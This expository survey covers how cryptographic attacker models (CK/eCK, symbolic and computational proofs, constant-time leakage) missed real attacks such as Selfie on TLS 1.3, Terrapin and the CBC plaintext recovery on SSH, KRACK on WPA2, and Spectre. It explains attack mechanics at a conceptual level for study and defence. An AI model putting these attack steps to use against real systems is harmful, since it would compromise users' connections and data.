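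Despite its name, the extended model (eCK) does not cover every attack in the original (CK). A running program may keep the hashed exponent of NAXOS in memory, where a session-state query would reveal it, while a randomness query returns only *x*. *Session-state Reveal is stronger than Ephemeral Key Reveal* (Cremers, 2008) showed that NAXOS does not meet its security requirements if the adversary may use session-state queries. *Formally and Practically Relating the CK, CK-HMQV, and eCK Security Models* (2009) gave, for each of the three models, attacks that the other two do not consider. A designer therefore has to choose a model according to what the device is likely to leak. An unreliable random number generator is a reason to prefer eCK, while malware that reads memory is a reason to choose a model with session-state queries.

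A proof in the eCK model also guarantees only a weak form of forward secrecy. An attacker can send *A* his own value in *B*'s name, record what *A* encrypts, and decrypt it after stealing *B*'s long-term key. The eCK freshness rule does not count this attack, because LaMacchia and colleagues thought that no two-message protocol could prevent it. *Beyond eCK* (Cremers and Feltz, 2012) showed that such protocols can prevent it and achieve full forward secrecy, even when the attacker can also obtain randomness.

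### Which assumptions a goal needs

In a symbolic tool such as Tamarin, a reveal query is a rule that sends a key over the network, where the attacker can pick it up. *From Specs to Apps* (2026) uses such rules for the messaging apps Signal and WhatsApp. In both models, the attacker can take every key that a user creates to set up conversations. In the Signal model, the attacker can also break Diffie–Hellman, using a rule that reveals the secret exponent behind any honest party's public value, so a proof against this attacker has to rely on Signal's additional post-quantum keys.

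An analyst can test a protocol against many attackers instead of choosing one. David Basin and Cas Cremers combined rules for stealing long-term keys, session keys, session state and randomness into a lattice of attacker models, and extended the Scyther tool to find which of these attackers a protocol withstands. If two protocols each withstand an attacker that breaks the other, neither is stronger. The later lattices of hash weaknesses use the same approach.

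The inverse question starts from a security goal and asks for the weakest assumptions that achieve it. Mittal and Thakkar (2026), in *Trust a Few*, answer it for assumptions about keys, nonces and channels. In their main example, *B* sends a nonce *N* to *A*, and *A* returns a signature on *N* and both names. *B* wants to be sure that *A* has just replied. There are three candidate assumptions: that *A*'s key is secret, that *B*'s key is secret, and that *N* is fresh. Without any of them, several attacks are possible:

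| Attack | Assumptions that would each stop it |
|---|---|
| The attacker has *A*'s key and signs *N* himself | *A*'s key is secret |
| *B* uses an old *N* again, and the attacker replays *A*'s old signature | *N* is fresh |
| The attacker has both keys and forges signatures in two sessions, one in each direction | *A*'s key is secret; *B*'s key is secret |

A set of assumptions is sufficient exactly when it contains at least one entry from every row. *B* therefore needs *A*'s key to be secret and *N* to be fresh. Those two assumptions also rule out the double forgery, so this goal doesn't depend on the secrecy of *B*'s own key.

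The smallest set of assumptions is not always unique. If *A* replies by encrypting *N* and the names under one shared key and then again under another, a forger needs both keys. Keeping either key secret is enough, so there are two smallest sets. Mittal and Thakkar prove that the smallest set is unique exactly when every minimal attack has only one assumption that stops it. An attack is minimal if no other attack's stopping assumptions are a proper subset of its own. Either of two assumptions stops the double forgery, but that attack is not minimal, so the smallest set is still unique in that case.

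The program proposes a smallest candidate set of assumptions and uses a protocol verifier to look for an attack that succeeds even when those assumptions hold. It then determines which assumptions would stop that attack, adds them as a new row and proposes another set. For 18 goals across ten protocols, the results matched those from trying every combination. With at most six candidate assumptions per goal, the choice of method made little practical difference, and the new method was not the fastest.

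For the original Needham–Schroeder protocol, no assumption about *A*'s or *B*'s private key is enough, because Lowe's attack requires neither key. With Lowe's repair, *B* needs only *A*'s key to be secret. In 2005, researchers found a man-in-the-middle attack on PKINIT, an extension of the Kerberos login system. In a simplified model of the repair that the standard adopted, the client can be sure of the server's identity as long as the server's key is secret, even if the client's own key is not. This result could help an engineer decide which keys to protect with expensive hardware. But the client's key may matter for other goals, such as the secrecy of the session key, which Mittal and Thakkar did not evaluate. Their assumptions also apply to an entire run, so unlike Basin and Cremers's rules, they cannot express forward secrecy, where the theft comes after the session.

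### Apple's Find My

Apple's Find My service locates lost devices that have no internet connection. The lost device broadcasts a public key over Bluetooth. Any Apple device nearby can use the key to encrypt its own location, which it uploads to Apple's servers for the owner to download and decrypt. The public key changes every 15 minutes to make the device hard to track.

All these keys derive from two secrets that the owner's device and the other device share when they are paired: a private key *d*₀ and a symmetric key *SK*₀. For each period *i*, both devices compute

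*SK*ᵢ = KDF(*SK*ᵢ₋₁, "update")

(*u*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ) = KDF(*SK*ᵢ, "diversify")

*d*ᵢ = *d*₀ · *u*ᵢ + *v*ᵢ

Here KDF is a key-derivation function, which works much like a hash, and *d*ᵢ is the private key that belongs to the current broadcast.

Sundararajan and Rithwik (2025), in *Symbolic verification of Apple's Find My location-tracking protocol*, modelled the system in Tamarin with separate reveal rules for *d*₀ and *SK*₀. Tamarin proved that the attacker cannot learn a later *d*ᵢ unless he has taken both secrets, because *SK*₀ gives him every *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ but he still needs *d*₀ to compute *d*ᵢ. Tamarin proved 10 of the 12 statements they formalised, including the secrecy of the reported location, and ran out of time on the other two, which were about the later symmetric keys.

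These proofs do not establish Apple's claim that it cannot track people through the service. The model can represent a dishonest Apple server only as an attacker who knows the pairing secrets, which leaves out most of what such a server could do. Anonymity is also defined by comparing runs of the protocol, and Sundararajan and Rithwik left it for future work because it is hard to prove in Tamarin. They had to rely on other researchers' reconstructions of the protocol because Apple does not publish the code.

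### Selfie: a party that talks to itself

The Selfie attack on TLS 1.3 succeeds without stealing any key. TLS normally uses certificates to authenticate a server, but two machines can skip them if they already share a secret, called a pre-shared key (PSK). Each then takes the other's knowledge of the PSK as proof of identity. Suppose an administrator installs the same PSK on *A* and *B*, and either may open a connection to the other. Drucker and Gueron, in *Selfie* (2019), showed that an attacker on the network can then do the following:

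1. *A* opens a connection to *B*, and the attacker intercepts the message.
2. The attacker sends the message back to *A*, which also accepts connections as a server.
3. *A*'s server side sees that the sender knows the PSK, and replies.
4. The attacker passes the reply to *A*'s client side, which also sees that the sender knows the PSK.

The client side of *A* finishes the exchange with *B* identified as its peer, although *A* is connected to itself. The attacker doesn't learn the PSK and cannot read anything. But if the two machines kept backups for each other, *A* could send a file intended for *B*, store it on its own disk and receive confirmation that a second machine had it.

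Drucker and Gueron demonstrated the attack on OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library. The proofs that preceded the TLS 1.3 standard had not covered a party running the protocol with itself. Housley and colleagues later stated the implicit assumption in *Guidance for External PSK Usage in TLS* (2022) that exactly one client and one server know each PSK, and that "they never switch roles".

Nadim Kobeissi, who had co-written one of the analyses, defended them a week after the attack appeared. In *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019), he argued that the researchers were right to focus on far more damaging attacks, such as those that had compromised whole sessions in earlier versions of TLS. He wrote that every analysis had described its scope and none had claimed to rule out an attack like Selfie. He also expected little practical harm, since a client that receives its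 own messages would probably treat the data as corrupt and drop the connection.

That expectation is reasonable for a web browser, which does not act as a server. It is less reasonable for networks of machines that accept the same requests from each other, which Drucker and Gueron had in mind. Kobeissi's account of his own models also weakens the argument about scope. His symbolic model treated authentication as correct even if the PSK authenticated the client to itself, so the theorem had the wrong goal. His computational model gave each PSK to only one client and one server, which "inadvertently" added a protection that the TLS standard lacked. Readers could not have learned of that assumption from a statement of scope, because it was unintentional.

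Bhandary, Zieglar and Nicholas (2021), in *Searching for Selfie in TLS 1.3 with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer*, tested whether a tool could have found the Selfie attack. The tool, CPSA, tries to list every essentially different way a protocol can run under given assumptions, instead of checking one stated property. It found Selfie and confirmed that two proposed repairs work. It also found a known impersonation attack that rules out another repair, in which the parties authenticate after the opening exchange. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and a person has to interpret the diagrams that CPSA produces. In a talk about the work, *Searching for Selfie Attack in TLS 1.3 with CPSA*, Bhandary suggested that earlier researchers had missed the attack perhaps because they did not look for it.

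Mittal and Thakkar found the same problem with Otway–Rees, an old key-exchange protocol. The protocol did not meet their goal under any set of assumptions about keys and nonces. With all the assumptions in place, every remaining attack had *A* and *B* as the same party, which the model had not ruled out. Once they required the two to be different, the protocol could meet the goal.

### Participants who cheat

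In secure computation, the participants do not trust one another. For example, two banks might want to know which customers appear on both their lists of suspected fraudsters without showing each other the lists. The attacker model therefore has to define how a dishonest participant may behave.

A passive participant, such as a curious employee who reads the logs, follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious participant may send anything, as Lowe's insider does. Protecting against malicious participants takes more work, because everyone has to show that their messages are correct without revealing the data behind them.

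In 2007 Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell proposed an intermediate model for covert attackers, who will cheat only if they are unlikely to be caught. Each protocol in this model has a deterrence factor ε, the minimum probability that honest participants detect an attempt to cheat. For example, bank *A* might prepare an encrypted version of the comparison program for bank *B* to run. A dishonest *A* could prepare a program that reveals *B*'s whole list. *B* therefore asks for ten copies, picks nine at random to open and inspect, and runs the tenth. If *A* has tampered with one copy, *B* finds it nine times out of ten, so ε = 0.9. This method would need a million copies to reduce the chance of undetected cheating to one in a million, so protocols against malicious participants need more elaborate checks.

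Let *G* be what *A* gains from cheating successfully and *L* what *A* loses if caught. If a cheat who is caught gains nothing, cheating does not pay when

ε · *L* > (1 − ε) · *G*

Suppose *B*'s list is worth £9,000 to *A*. With a detection rate of ε = 0.9, cheating brings in £900 on average, so any penalty above £1,000 makes it unprofitable. Aumann and Lindell also considered weaker definitions, under which a cheat may learn the other side's data even if caught. *A* is then certain to gain £9,000, so the penalty has to exceed £10,000, ten times as much for the same detection rate.

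The covert security theorem guarantees a detection rate against any efficient attacker, whether or not the attacker fears being caught. That fear matters only when someone concludes from the rate that nobody will cheat.

In *Rational Protocol Design* (2013), Juan Garay, Jonathan Katz and co-authors include the attacker's motives in the model. They treat security as a game in which a designer chooses a protocol and an attacker who knows the protocol then picks the most profitable attack. The attacker earns a payoff for each kind of break and pays for each participant he corrupts. A protocol can therefore be secure even if an attack exists, provided the attack is not worth its cost. If an outsider had to pay £1,000 to bribe someone at bank *A* in the example above, the expected return of £900 would not cover the bribe, even without a penalty. But the theorem depends on the figures. If a competitor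 would pay £20,000 for *B*'s list, the expected return rises to £2,000 and the protocol is no longer secure.

It is reasonable to assume that an attacker is rational or fears detection when the parties are organisations such as banks, which have known identities, contracts and reputations to lose. The victim must also be able to prove the cheating to others, or the cheat can deny it. Gilad Asharov and Claudio Orlandi designed protocols in 2012 that give the victim a certificate of cheating that anyone can check. The penalty must outweigh the largest plausible gain, including gains outside the protocol. The attacker must also care about the penalty, which is uncertain if the attacker is an AI system.

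The assumption that attackers fear detection is unsafe when cheaters can return under a new name. If a new account is free, *L* is close to zero, and an attacker who faces a 90 percent chance of detection will need ten attempts on average to succeed. The assumption is also unsafe against an intelligence agency that values one secret more than any fine, or a foreign criminal who can't be prosecuted. For a service open to anonymous strangers, designers should assume malicious participants.

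## SSH and Wi-Fi: proofs that held and attacks that worked

Selfie exposed an unintended assumption in the analyses of one protocol. SSH, which protects remote logins, and WPA2, which protects most Wi-Fi traffic, have been through longer cycles of proof, attack and repair. None of the attacks described here depended on a mistake in a proof.

An SSH (Secure Shell) connection begins with an unencrypted handshake, in which client and server agree on keys and the server proves its identity with a signature. After that, both sides send encrypted packets. In the original design, the sender puts a length field in front of each message, adds random padding, encrypts the result and attaches a MAC. Both sides also count the packets in each direction, and the MAC covers the current count, called the sequence number, which is never sent. If an attacker deletes, repeats or reorders encrypted packets,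 the two counts stop matching and the MAC check fails.

### A packet that arrives in pieces

In 2002 Mihir Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre proved a variant of this packet encryption secure. Their model treats decryption as one indivisible step that takes a complete packet and returns a message or an error. A real server receives data in pieces and must decrypt the length field at the front of a packet to find where the packet ends, so it acts on decrypted data before it can check the MAC.

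Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson used this in 2009 to recover plaintext, both from the variant in the proof and from the version in use. OpenSSH, then the leading implementation, used cipher block chaining (CBC) by default. In CBC, the sender combines each block of plaintext with the previous block of ciphertext before encrypting it. If *D* is the decryption of a single block, the receiver recovers block *i* as

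*p*ᵢ = *D*(*c*ᵢ) ⊕ *c*ᵢ₋₁

Suppose the attacker has recorded *c*ᵢ and wants to know *p*ᵢ. He sends *c*ᵢ to the server as the start of a new packet, and the server computes *D*(*c*ᵢ) ⊕ *v*, where *v* is the last ciphertext block of the previous packet. The attacker has seen *v* and *c*ᵢ₋₁, so anything he learns about the server's result gives him information about *p*ᵢ.

He learns about it from the server's reaction. The server reads the first 32 bits as a length, and OpenSSH 5.1 rejected lengths below 5 or above 2¹⁸ bytes. A random value passes only if its first 14 bits are zero, which happens about once in 2¹⁴ (16,384) attempts. When it passes, the attacker knows 14 bits of *p*ᵢ. A second check requires the packet to consist of whole blocks. The value passes both checks about once in 2¹⁸ (262,144) attempts. The server then waits for the stated number of bytes before it checks the MAC and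 closes the connection. By counting the bytes, the attacker learns all 32 bits, whereas guessing them would succeed only about once in four billion attempts.

The gap is that the model doesn't include servers that react to part of a packet. Each attempt usually ends the connection, so the attack mainly threatens programs that reconnect automatically and resend the same secret.

### Definitions that include fragments

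Later definitions let the adversary split ciphertexts at any point. In 2010 Paterson and Watson proved in such a model that SSH is secure when it uses counter mode (CTR), which encrypts by combining the plaintext with a stream of pseudorandom bits. In 2012 Boldyreva and colleagues gave a more general definition, in which decryption accepts a string of any length, keeps track of what has arrived, and returns any plaintext or errors it can release so far.

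As written, the 2012 definition allowed a trivial attack on every scheme, so no scheme could satisfy it. In 2016, Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues repaired this *wrong goal* in *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* and added a definition of integrity. The adversary breaks integrity if he can make the receiver output any plaintext from a stream of fragments that departs from what the sender sent. They proved that three newer options in OpenSSH meet both definitions. One is encrypt-then-MAC, which computes the MAC over the ciphertext instead of the plaintext. The others, AES-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305, each combine encryption and authentication.

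The extra realism made the proofs harder. Cryptographers often prove confidentiality against active attackers by proving integrity and a weaker form of confidentiality, which together imply the stronger one. That shortcut can fail when packets arrive in fragments and the receiver can return several kinds of error, as in SSH. Albrecht and colleagues also had to extract a precise description of each option from OpenSSH's code, which handled all of them in a single tangled path. This work uncovered an error in when OpenSSH checked the MAC in encrypt-then-MAC, which the developers corrected in version 7.3.

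Many servers were still using CBC years after the attack. Two scans of the internet, in late 2015 and early 2016, each found about 17 million SSH servers. The table counts those that preferred CBC and were probably vulnerable:

| Servers | First scan | Second scan |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH, open to the 2009 attack | 130,980 | 166,572 |
| OpenSSH, open only to a new timing attack | 19,359 | 21,392 |
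| Dropbear (a lightweight implementation), open to a variant of the 2009 attack | 886,449 | 816,359 |

The second row covers OpenSSH's first fix. From version 5.2, the server always waited for the maximum amount of data before closing the connection, so counting bytes no longer helped the attacker. But the server computed one MAC if the length was invalid and two if it was valid, so the attacker could tell the two cases apart by timing.

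### How early packets can vanish

*Terrapin Attack* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk, 2023) showed that an attacker on the network could delete packets from the start of an encrypted SSH connection without either side noticing. The attack affected encrypt-then-MAC and ChaCha20-Poly1305, two of the three options that the 2016 paper had proved secure.

It combines two features of SSH. The server's signature covers only selected parts of the handshake, and it leaves out "ignore" messages, which either side may send at any time and the receiver discards. The receiver still counts them, however, and SSH did not reset the counters when encryption began. Miller (2025), in *SSH Strict KEX extension*, gives an example with these packets from server to client:

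| Packet | Server's number | Client's number |
|---|---|---|
| List of supported algorithms | 0 | 0 |
| "Ignore" message, inserted by the attacker | – | 1 |
| Server's part of the key exchange | 1 | 2 |
| Switch to the new keys | 2 | 3 |
| *Encryption begins* | | |
| List of protocol extensions, deleted by the attacker | 3 | – |
| Permission to start logging in | 4 | 4 |

The inserted message puts the client's counter one ahead, and the deletion makes the two counters match again. The attacker forges nothing, since every MAC the client checks is genuine. He can delete more packets by inserting more messages beforehand.

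This gap is a *false assumption*. According to Bäumer and colleagues, the 2016 proofs assumed that both counters are at zero when encryption begins. Readers could hardly have noticed the assumption, because the paper left out the detailed descriptions of the encryption schemes, which later appeared in one author's 2020 thesis. The 2002 proof made the same assumption. The 2016 paper correctly states that the counter starts at zero when the connection is established, but several packets pass before encryption begins. The difference is harmless as long as nobody interferes with the handshake, because the two counters then still agree.

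In 2012, David Cadé and Bruno Blanchet analyzed SSH with CryptoVerif, a tool that could not keep a changing counter in memory. Their model therefore took the sequence numbers from outside, where the attacker controlled them, which accidentally gave the attacker the power needed for Terrapin. But they proved only that the server's identity was authentic and the session key secret. To find Terrapin, they would also have had to consider whether packets arrive complete and in order. Cédric Fournet had already described a similar, theoretical attack on a draft of TLS 1.3 in 2015, and the TLS designers changed the draft so that it reset its counters.

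Whether the attack works depends on what other state the receiver keeps between packets. With ChaCha20-Poly1305, SSH keeps only the sequence number, so every packet after the deletion decrypts correctly. Encrypt-then-MAC also accepts the next packet, because its MAC covers the ciphertext and the sequence number, but the receiver decrypts at least part of that packet to garbage. With CBC, only the first block is damaged and the connection may survive. In tests against CBC, the attack succeeded between 0.03 and 84 percent of the time, depending on the client and the method. SSH's original design computes the MAC over the plaintext, so the check fails. AES-GCM is immune because it uses a separate counter that the attacker cannot influence.

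A scan in October 2023 found about 15 million SSH servers, of which 71.6 percent supported an affected mode and 63.2 percent preferred one. The direct harm was limited, though, because a connection stalls if most of its early packets are missing. The attacker can delete the list of protocol extensions without stalling the connection, which may make the client use a weaker signature algorithm or switch off a defence that hides keystroke timing. Bäumer and colleagues found a more serious attack on AsyncSSH, a Python library that had errors of its own. An attacker with an account on the same server could log the victim into the attacker's account and take control of the session.

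### The repair and its implementations

OpenSSH's developers responded with "strict KEX" (key exchange). It requires each side to close the connection if it receives an unnecessary message during the first key exchange, and to reset its counters to zero whenever it switches to new keys. By February 2024, 28 of the 33 notified vendors had issued patches.

Bäumer and colleagues say that the reset makes SSH match the earlier models, in which the counters start at zero. The old theorems should therefore apply again, although the paper does not contain a new proof for the repaired protocol. In the slides *SSH*, Damien Miller of OpenSSH calls the repair a complete fix for Terrapin, but says it gives a weaker guarantee than hashing every handshake message would. For example, some implementations might not notice if an attacker appended data to a permitted message.

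A proof about strict KEX also guarantees little about a server that does not follow the strict KEX rules. Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning*, tested ten SSH servers with a program that infers a server's internal states from its replies. The program used 94 kinds of message and tried inserting up to two at every point in a normal handshake. Seven of the ten broke the specification by accepting messages they should have rejected.

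Two of the seven implementations had critical flaws. The SSH server in Erlang's Open Telecom Platform, common in network equipment, would run commands from a client that had not logged in. Tectia SSH, a commercial product, had a flaw like the one in AsyncSSH that let an attacker log a victim into the attacker's account. The counter reset, which is the second rule of strict KEX, made the Tectia attack easier. Without the reset, an inserted message shifts the counter, and the attacker has to delete a packet later to compensate. The reset removes that shift, so it can help an attacker when a server does not enforce the first rule.

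These are mismatches between implementation and specification, so they are again *false assumptions*. Ordinary testing tends to miss them because a compliant client never sends the forbidden messages, so a server that would accept them seems to work correctly. Many developers could not check their own patches because their software would not send such messages. Hashing the whole handshake would not have stopped the Erlang attack, because the attacker is the client and can compute a matching hash.

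### Letting the attacker set the counter

Earlier researchers kept their models small by analysing the handshake and the encrypted packets separately, but the Terrapin attack exploits the connection between them. Bäumer and colleagues wrote that finding the attack automatically would require a model that covers both together, keeps counters that can overflow, includes seemingly unimportant messages and treats each encryption mode separately.

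Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann (2026), in *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH*, avoid much of this work. They leave out the handshake and simply let the adversary set either side's sequence number before that side handles its first encrypted packet. He wins, in effect, if the receiver accepts a message other than the next one the sender sent. They analysed eight modes against three adversaries, who differ in what they know about the messages:

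| Mode | Sees only ciphertext | Also knows the messages | Chooses the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-GCM | Secure | Secure | Secure |
| Original design with CBC | Secure | Secure | Insecure |
| Original design with CTR | Secure | Insecure | Insecure |
| Original design with a stream cipher | Secure if the cipher is good; unproved for RC4, the cipher SSH uses | Insecure | Insecure |
| Encrypt-then-MAC (CBC, CTR or stream cipher) | Insecure | Insecure | Insecure |
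| ChaCha20-Poly1305 | Insecure | Insecure | Insecure |

Terrapin requires only the weakest of these adversaries, shown in the first column. The results prove the earlier observation that some modes were "unaffected". The modes labelled "insecure" carry very different risks. The attack on ChaCha20-Poly1305 almost always succeeds. The attack on the original design with CTR requires guessing four random bytes of padding, so it succeeds about once in 2³² attempts. For CBC with chosen messages, the attack succeeds once in 2⁷² attempts, which Schwenk and colleagues do not consider a practical threat.

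The model is also stricter than reality in that it counts any accepted garbage as a break, even if the receiving program would close the connection. It is more lenient in that it covers only integrity and its receiver decrypts whole packets, as in 2002. The original design with CBC therefore does well in the table, although the 2009 attack can recover its plaintext. Someone choosing a mode needs the fragment models as well, and AES-GCM is the only newer option with good results in both kinds of model.

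Even the theorem for AES-GCM requires the cipher's separate counter to be independent of the sequence number, and an implementer could violate that condition. If a programmer computed one from the other to avoid storing both, the attack would work.

### WPA2: two proofs with a gap between them

WPA2 encrypts traffic between a device, such as a laptop, and a Wi-Fi access point. Both start with a shared secret, which may be the network password, and derive a session key from it in a four-way handshake:

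| Message | Route | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access point → device | The access point's nonce |
| 2 | Device → access point | The device's nonce, with a MAC |
| 3 | Access point → device | The encrypted group key (for broadcasts), with a MAC |
| 4 | Device → access point | Confirmation, with a MAC |

The device can compute the session key after message 1, but it installs the key, or starts encrypting with it, only after message 3. Installing the key also sets a packet counter to zero. The device encrypts each packet using the next counter value as the nonce. Nonces need not be random but must never repeat under the same key.

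In 2005 researchers published proof sketches that the WPA2 handshake authenticates the parties and keeps the session key secret. Cryptographers had separately proved WPA2's main encryption method secure, provided that nonces do not repeat. Neither result showed that the handshake prevents nonces from repeating.

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published the key reinstallation attack, KRACK. The attacker sits between the device and the access point and blocks message 4. When the access point gets no reply, it sends message 3 again, as the standard requires. The device then installs the same key a second time and resets the counter to zero, so its next packets reuse earlier nonces. Two packets encrypted with the same key and nonce reveal information about each other, as with the repeated random string in Bull's protocol. Without the password, the attacker can decrypt and replay traffic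 and, under one of WPA2's three encryption methods, also forge packets in both directions.

Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, give three reasons why the 2005 analysis could not have revealed KRACK, each sufficient by itself:

- It modelled the handshake as a straight line, without the repeated messages that cause a second installation. This is a *missing behaviour*.
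- It did not represent the properties of the encryption, so repeated nonces gave the attacker nothing. This is a *missing power*.
- It tracked only one counter, the one for the group key, and took for granted that this counter always increases. Devices that follow the standard can violate this, so it is a *false assumption*.

Informal repairs did not fully prevent the attacks. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the two researchers bypassed both with new variants of the attack, some of which exploited a device's battery-saving sleep mode. They concluded that formal modelling would help to secure the standard.

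### Modelling the installation of a key

Cremers and colleagues built such a model in Tamarin. It treats deriving a key and installing it as separate events, and includes repeated messages, renewed handshakes, group keys and sleep mode. Messages wait in a queue, and the sender encrypts each one with whatever key is installed when it leaves the queue. Some of the 2018 variants exploited this delay between queuing and encryption.

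The model also weakens the usual assumption of perfect cryptography by adding a rule that an attacker who sees two different messages encrypted under the same key and nonce obtains the key. Real nonce reuse is usually less damaging, so this attacker is stronger than a real one. The attacker can also learn the shared secrets of some devices, as a real attacker might by watching somebody type a password.

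Without countermeasures, KRACK works in the model. Two of Vanhoef and Piessens's countermeasures are then added: a device must not reset the nonce of a key that is already installed, and it must delete the group key before going to sleep. With both in place, Tamarin proves that the session and group keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates both parties, as long as the relevant shared secrets have not leaked. Deleting the group key is meant to stop attackers from replaying broadcasts, but none of the proved properties covers such replays. Cremers and colleagues neither proved that a device can no longer reinstall a group key nor found a way to make it do so.

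The added detail made the proofs laborious. Tamarin could not prove the main properties directly, so the researchers divided the work into about 70 lemmas. The program took around two hours on an eight-core machine, nearly all of it for two lemmas stating that the access point and the device never reuse a nonce. Earlier analyses had left out this part of proving the session key secret. Three other lemmas needed human guidance.

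Some of this difficulty comes from WPA2 itself. The standard runs to more than 3,000 pages, and several of its mechanisms share counters and interact in ways that are hard to predict, so researchers could not easily verify them one at a time. Cremers and colleagues suspect that this is why WPA2 had received so much less analysis than TLS 1.3, whose design is easier to analyse. The 2025 SSH study similarly found that optional messages allow endlessly many different handshakes, which makes it infeasible to infer all of a server's states. Strict KEX bans these messages, which makes the handshake simple enough to examine completely, at least on servers that obey the ban.

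The WPA2 proof still leaves out side channels and errors in particular products. One such error, Kr00k, became public the same year. Some Wi-Fi chips kept encrypting and sending data after a device had disconnected. The standard does not allow this, so the model does not include it. Attackers can also still record a handshake and test password guesses offline, a weakness in WPA2's design that its successor, WPA3, is meant to remove.

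## Timing, caches and speculative execution

The WPA2 proof covers an attacker who sees the messages on the network. A real attacker can also measure how long a device takes to send them. If his program runs on the same machine as the victim's, as often happens in the cloud, he can also find out which parts of memory the victim's program uses. Such leaks through the physical effects of running a program are called side channels. The leakage model is the part of the attacker model that specifies what the attacker learns from them.

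### A tag compared byte by byte

Suppose a server checks a 16-byte authentication tag by comparing it with the correct tag one byte at a time, stopping at the first difference. An attacker without the key wants a valid tag for a message of his own. If he learns only whether the server accepts, he may have to try all 2¹²⁸ tags.

The comparison takes slightly longer for each correct byte at the start. If the attacker can tell from the timing which byte was the first wrong one, he can try up to 256 values for the first byte, keep the right one and move on to the next. He needs at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 tries, although he may have to repeat each one many times to average out noise.

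The attack does not contradict the proof that the tags are unforgeable, because the adversary in that security game receives yes-or-no answers from the challenger and cannot time them. Timing is a *missing power* in the model. The usual fix is to compare all 16 bytes every time, collect the differences and check the result only at the end.

### The constant-time model

Proving anything about running times in seconds would require a complete description of the processor. The constant-time model instead lists the events that influence the running time and gives them all to the attacker. In the version that Barthe describes, a run leaks:

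- the condition of every branch, meaning every point where the program chooses between two paths;
- the address of every memory access;
- in some versions, the operands (inputs) of instructions whose running time depends on them.

Addresses matter because of the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. A read from the cache takes a few cycles (ticks of the processor's clock), while a read from main memory can take hundreds. An attacker on the same machine can time his own reads to work out which parts of the cache another program has used. He usually learns only which block of 64 or 128 bytes the program touched, but in the model he learns the full address.

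Let Leak(*P*, *s*) be the sequence of everything that program *P* leaks when it starts in state *s*. *P* is constant-time if

Leak(*P*, *s*) = Leak(*P*, *s*′)

for all states *s* and *s*′ that differ only in secrets. This is noninterference, with the leakage as what the attacker observes. The name is slightly misleading, because a constant-time program may take longer for a longer message if the length is public.

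Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, uses small programs to show how far leakage depends on the processor. These are four of them in simplified form:

| Program | Where it leaks the secret |
|---|---|
| Waits 1 second or 100 seconds, depending on a secret bit | On every processor |
| Multiplies an input by a secret | On processors with a shortcut for multiplying by zero |
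| Returns 23 or 42, depending on a secret bit | On most processors, because one path takes a few cycles longer |
| Reads memory at a secret address, then at an address the attacker chooses | On processors with a data cache, but perhaps not on simple ones without it |

The constant-time model rejects the first, third and last programs on any processor. It rejects the multiplication only if multiplication is listed as a variable-time instruction.

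### Checking two runs at once

The constant-time property compares two runs of a program, but most verification tools examine one run at a time. Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues (2016), in *Verifying Constant-Time Implementations*, therefore build a product program, which simulates two runs of the original side by side. The runs have the same public inputs but may have different secrets. Whenever the runs are about to leak something, the product program checks that both leak the same value. If no check can fail, the original program is constant-time.

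With the early-exit comparison, a check fails at the first byte if that byte is right in one run and wrong in the other. The repaired version reads the same 16 positions in both runs, so its checks succeed. Its result still depends on the secret tag, so the proof has to treat the result as public. This is harmless because the server tells the sender whether it accepted the message.

Other tools run a program with several secret keys and compare the recorded traces. *DALC-CT* (2026) describes one that detected the leak in every leaky example in its test set within a few rounds. A difference between traces reveals a possible leak, but the program may still leak with untested keys even if all the traces match.

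### How a compiler can undo the work

A correct compiler may not preserve security properties, and the constant-time property is easily lost. For example, a programmer may write an expression that chooses between two values, which the compiler can translate into a single instruction that behaves the same way for either choice. *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* (2024) warns that the compiler may produce a branch instead, depending on its version and settings.

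Compilers can also recognise what a constant-time comparison computes and substitute a faster version that leaks, according to *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025). That would undo the repair of the tag comparison. The paper also cites exploitable flaws in Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, and in HQC, another post-quantum scheme. The source code divided a secret number by a constant, and compilers translated the division into machine instructions whose timing depended on that number.

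*Breaking Bad* (2024) looked for such changes in several cryptographic libraries, using 17 versions of two compilers, seven optimisation levels and six processor architectures. It found branches and memory accesses that depended on the secret key. In one case, the compiler LLVM seems to have turned a single condition into two branches, and the key determined which one the program took. The study did not establish whether attackers could exploit any of these branches or memory accesses.

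One remedy is to check the code after optimisation. Almeida and colleagues' tool, ct-verif, does this for LLVM. Microsoft's *Verifying Constant-Time Implementations*, a summary of a talk, points out that users of ct-verif therefore do not have to trust most of the compiler. Another remedy is to use a compiler that preserves the constant-time property, such as Jasmin. Both approaches still rely on the list of what each machine instruction leaks, and three attacks showed that this list was incomplete.

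### Spectre: instructions that should not have run

A processor often reaches a branch before it has the data to decide which way to go. It predicts the outcome and continues without waiting, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results and returns to the branch. Designers had assumed that wrong predictions did not affect security, because the program never receives the discarded results.

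*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that a processor's wrong predictions leave traces in the cache. Suppose a program receives a position *x* from an untrusted source. If *x* lies within a table, the program reads the entry there and uses it to compute the address of a second read. If *x* is too large, the program should skip both reads, but a processor that predicts the check will succeed may perform them before the check finishes. The first read then fetches a secret from beyond the end of the table, and the second loads into the cache a block of memory whose address depends on that secret. The processor does not undo the change to the cache, so an attacker can detect it by timing.

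The constant-time model classifies this program as safe. When *x* is too large, the trace contains only the failed check, regardless of what secret lies beyond the table. The gap is a *missing behaviour*, because the model includes only instructions that the program's logic allows.

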